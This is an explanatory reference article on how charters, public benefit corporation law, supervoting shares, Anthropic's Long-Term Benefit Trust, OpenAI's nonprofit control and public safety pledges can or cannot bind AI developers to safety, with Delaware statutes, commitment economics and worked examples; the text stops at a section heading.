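# Charters, Share Structures, Trusts and Public Pledges as Ways to Bind AI Developers to Safety

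## Why is it hard for an AI company to bind itself to safety?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. Five of the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of these companies say that their own technology could do catastrophic harm, and some have tried to tie their hands in advance, so that they will still put safety first on the day when that costs a great deal of money. The main devices are these:

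- A purpose clause writes a public aim into the company's legal charter, usually by making it a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose.
- Supervoting shares carry far more votes than their economic value would give them, so founders can sell most of a company and still control it.
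- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company and the power to elect a majority of its directors.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company and can remove them.
- A public pledge is a promise about future conduct that a company publishes, such as a safety framework: rules for testing models and for what the company will do when they reach dangerous capabilities.

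To see what any of these changes, it helps to know how an ordinary company works.

### Who runs a company

Most large American companies, Anthropic among them, incorporate in Delaware. The founders create the company by filing a certificate of incorporation with the state. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* requires the certificate to state the company's purpose and, if it has more than one class of share, the powers of each class. The purpose can be as broad as "any lawful act or activity".

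The law textbook Open Casebook stresses that the board of directors, not the shareholders, manages a company's business. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive's team hires and manages everyone else. Shareholders who dislike the board's decisions can replace the board. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director without giving a reason. But a certificate of incorporation can give one class of shares the right to elect its own directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without giving a reason. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit each hold such a class.

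Directors also owe a legal duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders rather than for themselves, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts enforce the duty of care leniently. *The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes the "business judgment rule", under which a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most directors have no conflicting interest and the board acts carefully and in good faith. A board therefore has a strong defence if it reads the test results and still releases a risky model, or if it holds back a profitable one.

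The pressure toward profit comes mostly from stockholders' power over directors. When Anthropic explained its trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the main ways of holding directors accountable all push them toward stockholders' financial interests. Customers and suppliers can bargain over terms, but the general public has no contract with the company, so it cannot charge the company for the risks it imposes.

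Formal rights are only part of the leverage over an AI company. Founders may have the staff's loyalty as well as votes. Employees can quit, investors can refuse to fund the next round, customers can leave, and compute suppliers can withhold the chips and data centres that training requires. Governments can legislate, sue or attach conditions to an approval. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, but they usually need the developer's permission. The public mostly has to act through one of these groups.

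*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that safety-minded founders have weakened ordinary shareholders but left themselves open to "superstakeholders". These are the scarce employees and large technology suppliers that an AI company cannot do without and that also hold a stake in its future profits. For example, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had the leverage to bring Sam Altman back within days of his dismissal as chief executive in November 2023.

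### Two documents called a charter

Here, "charter" on its own means a company's certificate of incorporation, as lawyers use the word. The OpenAI Charter, by contrast, is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which sets out the conditions on which the state would not object to the company's restructuring, uses the word in both senses. Paragraph 4 requires the new for-profit company to publish the "OpenAI Charter". Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of mission in the "PBC Delaware charter".

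Changing a company's legal charter, its certificate of incorporation, takes some work. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* requires the board to propose the change and, in most cases, holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve it. Holders of a class of shares vote separately on any change that would harm that class's special rights. Founders can also require a larger vote for some actions. If the certificate requires a two-thirds vote for an action, removing that requirement also takes a two-thirds vote. But the board and enough shareholders can together rewrite even the company's purpose, so the certificate is not, as Open Casebook puts it, a "forever" contract.

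A statement of principles has no such procedure. The OpenAI Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In April 2026, Altman set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (2026), and this promise is not among them. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

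The agreement with California makes it less clear whether the promise has lapsed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, interprets the agreement as requiring the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, and wants OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the promise. The wording only modestly supports that interpretation. The agreement obliges the company to publish the Charter and describes its contents as the principles the company "will use", but includes no separate duty to stop or to assist.

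### A promise made early and tested late

People can sometimes gain by giving up freedom of action. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000, and who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to the buyer, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

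Schelling also saw that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The commitment holds only while the person who can waive it cannot be reached or has no reason to make a deal. An AI company is in a similar position if the directors or investors who can waive its safety promise stand to profit from dropping it.

Schelling (1980) writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Textbooks list this right among the privileges of a corporation. A company that no court could reach would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could rely on its word.

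A promise can fail even when it is made in good faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, so a government that wants the best for its citizens might announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But people know that once the houses are standing, a government with the same aim will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and the government then builds dams and levees.

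The general argument needs only two periods. Let $\pi_2$ be the government's policy in the second period, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what the public does in each period, and $S$ the social objective. The public acts first, on its expectation of the later policy, so $x_1$ depends on $\pi_2$. If the government could commit itself at the start, the best policy would satisfy

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

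The last term is the value of being believed. It multiplies how far the expected policy shifts early behaviour, $x_1$, by how much that behaviour matters. By the second period, $x_1$ is in the past, so the term drops out. A government free to choose again will then generally choose a different policy, which economists call time inconsistency.

An AI developer can face the same problem as the government. For example, it might promise in its first year never to release a model that fails a test for helping people make biological weapons. Safety-minded engineers join, officials hold off on regulation, and customers sign up. In the third year, a model fails the test while a rival is about to launch. The developer has already gained most of what the promise could bring, and keeping it now would mostly hurt the company. Even if the managers were sincere in the first year, anyone who foresaw this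 situation had reason to trust the promise less from the start.

Keeping a safety promise is harder for the developer than keeping a promise is for the government, because the developer's managers answer to shareholders while much of the harm would fall on others. But the developer also has an advantage over the government, since it will want people to believe its next promise and so has a reason to keep this one.

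Economists' usual remedy is to change the institution that makes the later decision. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004) traced the central-bank reforms of the 1990s to this line of research. Schelling had described a similar tactic in bargaining, where one party brings in an agent whose incentives differ from its own. Giving a trust or a nonprofit power over an AI company's board is an attempt to do the same.

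### Four tests for a commitment

Four questions show how far a given commitment escapes the problem.

1. Who can change it? If the company can rewrite a promise alone, outsiders have learned its current intentions and little more. It matters whether somebody with different interests has to agree.
2. Who can see a breach? Schelling noted that people often cannot observe whether the other side has performed, and so tie the bargain to something they can observe, as when a firm pays commission on sales instead of rewarding effort. Outsiders cannot easily check a promise to "test thoroughly". They can check a promise to publish the results by a certain date.
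3. Who can enforce it? Somebody needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, or another power such as removing directors. That person also needs a reason to use it.
4. What does a breach cost the company? Fines and damages count, and so do lost staff, lost customers and lost trust. Many agreements hold, on Schelling's account, only because future dealings are worth more to each side than cheating once.

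The stop-and-assist promise does poorly on all four. OpenAI wrote it alone and, at least before the agreement with California, could drop it without anyone's consent. A breach would be hard to spot, because OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, gave only a "typical" trigger (a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years) and did not name anyone to judge whether a rival was "value-aligned". The text gives no one a right to enforce the promise, and the only obvious penalty for a breach is damage to OpenAI's reputation.

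### When a commitment binds

The tests combine into a rough inequality, which is this reference's own device and does not come from the works above. Let $G$ be the company's gain from breaking a commitment, $p$ the chance that someone detects the breach, $L$ the company's loss if they do, and $A$ the cost of lawfully changing the commitment first. The company has three options. Keeping its word gains it nothing extra. Breaking its word gains it $G - pL$ on average. Changing the commitment and then doing as it likes gains it $G - A$. It keeps its word only if both of the alternatives lose money:

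$$G < pL \quad \text{and} \quad G < A.$$

Suppose a developer has promised to hold every new model back for three months of outside testing. A rival is about to launch, and skipping the tests would bring in an extra $500 million. Outsiders have an even chance of finding out, and if they do, lawsuits, resignations and cancelled contracts will cost the developer $4 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, four times the gain, so on these figures the developer appears to have a strong incentive to keep its promise.

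But the promise is in a policy on the company's website. Amending it takes a few meetings and a couple of days of bad press, at a cost of perhaps $5 million. So the company amends the policy, skips the tests and comes out $495 million ahead without breaking any promise. Raising the penalty for breaking the promise from $4 billion to $40 billion makes no difference, because the company never pays it. If amending the promise cost $1 billion, the company would lose money whether it broke the promise or amended it, so the promise would bind. It would stop binding if the chance of detection fell to one in ten, because the expected loss from breaking it, with a $4 billion penalty, would be $400 million, less than the gain.

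Of the four quantities, $G$ may well change the most. When a company makes its promise, it may have no dangerous model to release and no rival close behind. $G$ is then near zero and almost any promise would hold, but the promise is tested later, when $G$ has changed.

Putting a commitment in a charter does not guarantee a high $A$ either. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, records that xAI, which Elon Musk founded, amended its charter in April 2023 to become a Nevada benefit corporation and amended it again in May 2024 to stop being one. The company still described itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025, before news of the change came out. When the people who run a company also control the votes, an amendment can require little more than paperwork, and few outsiders may notice it for a year.

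The inequality ignores the fact that several people make a company's decisions, and they may care about more than its profit. A director who believes in the mission may keep an unprofitable promise, and a chief executive may break one that the company would do better to keep. The inequality also leaves out the harm a commitment can do if it is too hard to change. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now calls the worry misplaced. A charter clause against releasing weights would have stayed in force after the reason for it was gone. Anthropic faced the same tension over its trust. It wanted the trust to be hard to undo, but it also called it an experiment and let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent.

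A company can partly avoid this problem by writing rules that set different responses in advance for different situations. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* calls such rules "activist". Safety frameworks take this form, with the company taking specified precautions if tests show a specified dangerous ability. These rules still don't cover situations that nobody thought of when writing them.

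## What does a safety purpose in the legal charter require of directors?

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the same state law governs what their directors owe the public. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* has eight short sections, and the four most important cover the company's stated purpose, the directors' duty, the company's reports and the right to sue.

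### The duty to balance

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. It defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative effect, on any group of people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. An AI developer could choose "reducing the risk that AI systems cause mass casualties" or something much vaguer, because the statute does not define how specific the benefit has to be.

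Section 365 contains the balancing duty itself, but gives no weights. Stockholders' money, the people affected and the named benefit have no order of priority, and none of the three has a minimum that the board must respect. (OpenAI's restructuring agreements add a stricter rule for safety decisions, on which its directors may consider only the mission.)

Suppose a PBC would earn an extra $3 billion by launching a model now instead of in six months, and its safety team estimates a 1% chance that the early launch will help someone carry out a serious attack. The board would meet its duty by waiting, and probably also by launching, because under section 365 a decision is enough if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The board could breach its duty by never looking at the safety team's estimate, or if the directors who voted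 for the launch were secretly being paid by a customer, but it is very unlikely to breach it by giving the 1% risk too little weight.

Owning shares counts as a conflict of interest here only if it would also count as one in an ordinary company. A founder who stands to gain billions from the launch can therefore be "disinterested".

The directors' own money is also fairly safe. Delaware lets a company's charter free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365, if the directors had no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as either, unless the charter provides otherwise. So a stockholder who won such a case would usually get a court order at most. A developer that wanted its purpose clause to have more force could state in its charter that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty.

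### What the company has to report

A stockholder who wants to challenge the balance has to find out how the board struck it. Section 366 requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement covers the objectives the board has set for the public benefit, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the company's own assessment of how well it did. A charter or bylaws can require more, such as yearly statements, publication or an outside certifier, but the law does not.

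Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) goes beyond the minimum. The company made the report public, promised a new one each year and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the closing commentary. The first of the report's five "pillars" is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved, which is a demanding goal but hard to measure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, raised a related problem in Ortutay's Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). She said that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about what public benefit means or how to measure it.

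Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, was more hopeful when he spoke to Ortutay. He expects Anthropic's stock market listing to bring out much more information, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors will keep asking. But investors mostly ask about things that affect the share price, so they would want to know about a safety failure that could lead to lawsuits, and might care less about one whose harm fell on strangers.

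### Who can sue

People whom an AI company harms cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 365, the purpose clause gives directors no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit or the company's effects on them. If criminals used a PBC's model to shut down a hospital, the patients could not sue the directors for giving public safety too little weight. They might still sue the company for negligence or for selling a defective product, because the section rules out only duties that come from the company's PBC status.

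Under Section 367, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The plaintiffs must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. The section has no exception for a state attorney general. An ordinary Delaware company has no such threshold, as Open Casebook points out, so a holder of a single share can sue on the company's behalf.

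Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83.00 on November 18, 2026, the day before they were due to start trading on Nasdaq. At that price the stake needed to sue is

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{\$83} \approx 24{,}100 \text{ shares}.$$

The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and 2% of that is $30 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the valuation as "fully diluted", so it includes shares the company may still have to issue, such as those promised to staff. Section 367 counts only outstanding shares, and 2% of those is worth somewhat less than $30 billion, but still thousands of times more than $2 million.

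The listing therefore made it much easier for small shareholders to qualify to sue. In May 2026, when Anthropic was still private, investors valued it at $965 billion, and a plaintiff would have needed about $19 billion of stock. Now 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the threshold together. They would still have to satisfy the usual rules for suits on a company's behalf, including having owned stock when the board made the decision they object to.

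Stockholders who have the right to sue may have little reason to use it, because most of them bought the shares to make money and a risky launch may well raise the price. They can also sue under section 367 to challenge a cautious decision, since their own financial interests are one of the three things the board must balance. An investor with $2 million of stock could argue that the board gave too little weight to profit when it delayed a launch by six months, though the same lenient test would protect the board.

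No Delaware court appears to have enforced the balancing duty against a board, perhaps partly because few PBCs trade on an exchange. Ortutay names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems among those that do, all much smaller than Anthropic, and calls the prospect of PBCs worth trillions "uncharted territory". The statute also discourages lawsuits, because its test is very forgiving to directors and plaintiffs who win can expect no damages from them. If a board breaks its duty, the company's loss ($L$ in the inequality above) will therefore come mostly through its reputation and its staff, not from a court.

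### How the purpose clauses compare

A court could apply a purpose clause more easily if it were more specific. Anthropic's current clause is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of ...", as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, from certificates that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware. OpenAI's PBC must advance OpenAI's mission, which the Future of Life Institute records as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". Under the mission's second sentence, OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but will also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps others to do so.

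| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "develop and maintain" | "ensure" |
| Technology | "advanced AI" | "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" |
| Standard of care | "responsibly" | None in the first sentence; "safe and beneficial" in the second |
| Who benefits | "humanity", over the "long term" | "all of humanity" |
| Success by others | Not mentioned | Fulfils the mission if OpenAI's work helped |

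The two companies' stated purposes differ most in their verbs. Anthropic's clause describes an activity, to "develop" AI, so its board could easily defend a delay as responsible development but would have more trouble defending a permanent halt. OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" an outcome, so its board could stop building models altogether and still serve the mission by helping somebody else achieve it. But a company that has to guarantee how AGI turns out may also conclude that it must build AGI first.

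"Advanced AI" in Anthropic's purpose plainly covers the models it sells today. OpenAI's definition of AGI sets a much higher bar, so its mission, read literally, may not cover harm from a weaker model. OpenAI's directors would still have to weigh that harm, because section 365 covers everyone the company materially affects. "Long term" helps an Anthropic director who wants to accept a loss now to benefit later generations. "All of humanity" gives an OpenAI director a better argument against a plan that would benefit only a few countries.

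Neither main clause contains the word "safe" or names a test, a danger level or an action the company must take. A judge could not easily point to a model launch that either one forbids.

### Changing or dropping the purpose

Anthropic has rewritten its purpose clause once. Willison found that its 2021 certificate committed it to developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that every later version he saw, up to 2024, has the long-term wording. The new clause suits a company worried about catastrophe better than the old one. The change also shows that a company can rewrite its purpose clause without much public notice.

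A PBC can delete or change its public benefit through the ordinary procedure for amending a charter, in which the board proposes the amendment and a majority of the stock approves it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required two-thirds of the vote. Delaware also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who opposed their company's conversion into a PBC, so that they could have a court value their shares and take cash instead. The legislature removed these rules in 2020, which made it easier for a company to become a PBC, as Veeva did in 2021, and to stop being one. Holders of just over a third of the votes could previously block a company from dropping its purpose, but blocking it now takes half of the votes unless the charter provides otherwise.

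Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, states that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. If the ordinary rule for charter amendments applies, the founders alone could approve or block a new purpose clause. But the board would have to propose it first, and the trust generally elects a majority of the directors.

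A charter can make amendment harder by requiring a supermajority or by giving one class of shares a veto. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes an earlier version of the company's charter in which changes to two articles needed both a stockholder supermajority and the votes of 75% of the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) analyzed the charter as it stood shortly before the listing and found that nobody could convert the trust's Class T share into common stock without the trust's consent.

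Both of these protected the trust's position. The two articles that AI Lab Watch names cover the terms of the company's stock and the amendment procedure, not the company's purpose. A company could protect its purpose clause in the same way, for example by requiring the trust's consent to change it. But that would do little as long as the clause allows almost any launch.

### How xAI gave up its PBC status

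Musk's company xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company, according to the Future of Life Institute, and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, that April. Its stated purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment", did not mention AI. In May 2024 it amended its charter again to end its benefit corporation status.

As written, Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* explained that xAI had to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and publish a report. xAI never published one, according to a news summary on Dailymotion. It was a benefit corporation for only about thirteen months, so perhaps no more than one report was due.

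For more than a year, hardly anyone outside xAI seems to have noticed that it had given up its benefit corporation status. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and from November 2024 xAI described itself in that case as a Nevada benefit corporation. It was still doing so in May 2025, when Fortune (2025) also listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the PBC form. CNBC reported the change on August 25, 2025, based on filings that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, had found. The records had been on file with Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* noted, so anyone who looked could have found them fifteen months earlier.

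xAI's legal form has changed again since then. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), dated January 31, 2026, names the company as X.AI Holdings Corp., a Nevada corporation. The deal closed on February 2. Nevada filings made afterwards list SpaceX as the "managing member" of X.AI Holdings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*. Corporations have directors and stockholders, while limited liability companies have members, so xAI is now most likely a Nevada limited liability company under SpaceX's control. SpaceX itself is a Texas corporation, as SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms. A purpose clause in xAI's own papers would now mean little even if it had one, because its parent could remove it.

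### Is permission worth anything?

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who designed the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue the mission alongside profit. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* web page says the form "requires" the company to balance the two. Both are accurate, because the board must balance them but the law accepts almost any honest balance. In practice, the law therefore permits directors to be cautious but does not compel them to be.

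A sceptic can go further and argue that directors had this permission all along. The business judgment rule already protects the board of an ordinary company that holds back a model, as long as the board can connect the delay to the company's own interests. This is usually easy, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. On this view, PBC status gives boards very little new freedom to hold back a model, and it doesn't restrict careless boards any further.

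The permission matters more when caution costs stockholders money they will never get back. Gadinis gave Ortutay the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, he said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Gadinis probably overstates how tightly the law bound them, since Delaware boards have considerable freedom to turn down a bid. But once an ordinary company's board decides to sell the company for cash, courts expect it to seek the best price it can reasonably get, almost regardless of who the buyer is.

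Suppose an AI developer has a market value of $200 billion. A rival with a poor safety record offers 50% more than that, and a more careful buyer offers 20% more. If the board chose the careful buyer, stockholders would give up $60 billion, and most of the benefit would go to people who own no shares. Directors of an ordinary company would struggle to defend that choice in court, but directors of a PBC could openly record that they took the lower price for the sake of public safety, and section 365 would probably protect them.

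It would protect them only from a lawsuit, though. Stockholders who want the extra $60 billion can also vote, and PBC law doesn't stop a majority from replacing the directors or refusing to approve the sale. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* treats PBC status as the "baseline" and the trust as an addition to it.

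## What do founders' supervoting shares protect, and from whom?

Founders who keep most of the votes can stop other stockholders from voting out a cautious board. Founders have that control at Meta, at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Anthropic's founders gained a majority of the votes in November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq.

### How votes come apart from ownership

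An ordinary share carries one vote and a claim on the company's profits. A charter can separate the two by creating several classes of stock. In the usual dual-class company, the founders keep shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one. If founders own a fraction $e$ of all the shares, each with $k$ votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote, the founders' fraction of the votes is

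$$v=\frac{ke}{ke+(1-e)}.$$

This is more than half whenever $e$ is greater than $1/(k+1)$. With ten votes a share, founders need more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1%. If they sell or give away enough stock to fall below that, they lose their majority.

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, Benzinga reported in August 2026, though that share may have changed since. Meta's supervoting shares carry ten votes each, so by the formula a stake of about 13% is enough to give him 60% of the votes. According to a headline beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions.

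Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held just over half of the votes between them, also through ten-vote shares, and the company has another class of shares with no votes. SpaceX has a dual-class structure too. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, SpaceX's 2026 listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic plans to spread control over a group.

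### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before 2026. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the company was preparing a special class of stock to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. In September, the company asked its existing shareholders to approve a plan that The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compared to the arrangement at Palantir, a data-analysis company whose three founders share a special class of stock.

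The resulting structure has five share classes. One, Class T, is a single share that lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect four of the seven directors. The other four work as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
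| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None; it votes only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, the "Founder LLC" | 50.1%, from one share | No |

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest partners from voting in its elections. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google also joined Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC in a $26 billion private purchase, all of it in Class N. If a partner sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to Class A and the buyer can vote. But the buyer's votes come out of the 49.9% that all Class A holders share, so these sales cannot reduce the founders' majority. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute that majority either (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who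 will really control Claude*).

The trust chooses four directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Before the listing, as loops found, common stockholders elected two of the three (Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president), and holders of preferred stock, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected the third. The founders can now outvote everyone else for all three seats. Outside investors therefore gave up their one seat, while the trust kept its four.

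Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's requirements, such as an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### How seven people cast one vote

The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. They decide by majority, so any four of them control the Class F share (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026). Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic told Dina that it is "still fair" to call him one (Dina, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

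If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A holders' votes. Seven people voting yes or no always produce a majority, so this rule matters only if someone abstains, there are more than two options, or a member has left.

Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three against three over a takeover bid, and Class A holders favour the bid by 70% to 30%. The founders' 50.1% of the vote then also splits 70 to 30, and the bid passes the stockholder vote. Although the structure is meant to shield the company from the market, three founders who side with investors can therefore win by holding out for a deadlock, while founders who want to resist investors need a majority.

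Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Class F disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the number of people needed for control falls as founders leave. With three members left, two could direct half of Anthropic's votes.

After Class F ends, the board divides into three groups of similar size that serve staggered three-year terms. Stockholders who want to replace a majority of a seven-person board need at least two annual elections, even if they can vote on every seat. Delaware law also normally lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. Companies once widely used staggered terms to defend against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect the whole board every year. At Anthropic, staggered terms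 would slow a buyer who wanted the technology for purposes the founders feared, but they would equally slow investors who thought the board had become careless.

### Ten percent of the company, then two

The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg gives a second figure from which the size of the whole company follows: the Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million Class N shares, which make up roughly 5% of the company. That implies about 16.9 billion shares in all, so the founders' combined stake is

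$$\frac{7\times 240\text{ million}}{16.9\text{ billion}}=\frac{1.68\text{ billion}}{16.9\text{ billion}}\approx 9.9\%.$$

Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity. Together they would then own 336 million shares, about 2% of the company, and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would control the vote with about 0.2% of the stock.

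With ordinary supervoting shares, the founders would have had to choose between giving their money away and staying in control. If their shares had carried ten votes each and all others one, they would have about 52% of the votes today and about 17% after honouring their pledges. Class F spares them that choice, which is good for the charities, but it also lets them keep control without having much to lose if the company goes wrong.

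The founders currently have about 57% of the vote, with 50.1% from Class F and about 7 percentage points from their Class A shares. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund hold about a third of the company in non-voting shares, so the founders own roughly 15% of Class A. Without Class F, they would have only that 15% of the vote.

### Do dual-class companies do better?

Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. The average over the previous four and a half decades was about 10%.

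Investors who complain about having no votes have earned good returns on average. Ritter compared newly listed technology companies with comparable stocks and found that, over their first three years, the dual-class companies beat the comparison stocks by about 19 percentage points, while the single-class companies trailed theirs by 2.4 points.

These figures do not show that the share structure caused the returns. Founders can usually demand extra votes only when investors are eager to buy shares in their companies, so the dual-class group probably contained better businesses to begin with. A few very large successes can also raise an average, and three years is short compared with how long founders tend to keep their votes.

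Research on older companies is less favourable to dual-class shares. In *Sticking Around Too Long?*, Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely (2019) compared dual-class and single-class companies as they aged. Young dual-class companies traded at a premium to single-class ones and were at least as efficient. As they matured, the premium disappeared and they fell behind on profit margins, innovation and output per worker.

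Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission, made a narrower comparison in a 2018 speech, between dual-class companies with a "sunset", a date or event that ends the extra votes, and those without one. Seven or more years after listing, companies without a sunset traded at a significant discount to those with one. Founders who accept a sunset may differ in other ways from those who refuse, so this comparison has a selection problem too. Still, both studies fit the idea that a founder's vision is most valuable early on, when outsiders understand the business least, and that being unable to replace the founder does more harm as time passes.

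All of this research measures value to investors. A company could earn excellent returns while imposing large risks on people who own none of its shares, and Ritter's data would not show those risks. The studies bear on safety only indirectly, as evidence of what happens when nobody can remove a company's managers.

### A shield for any kind of founder

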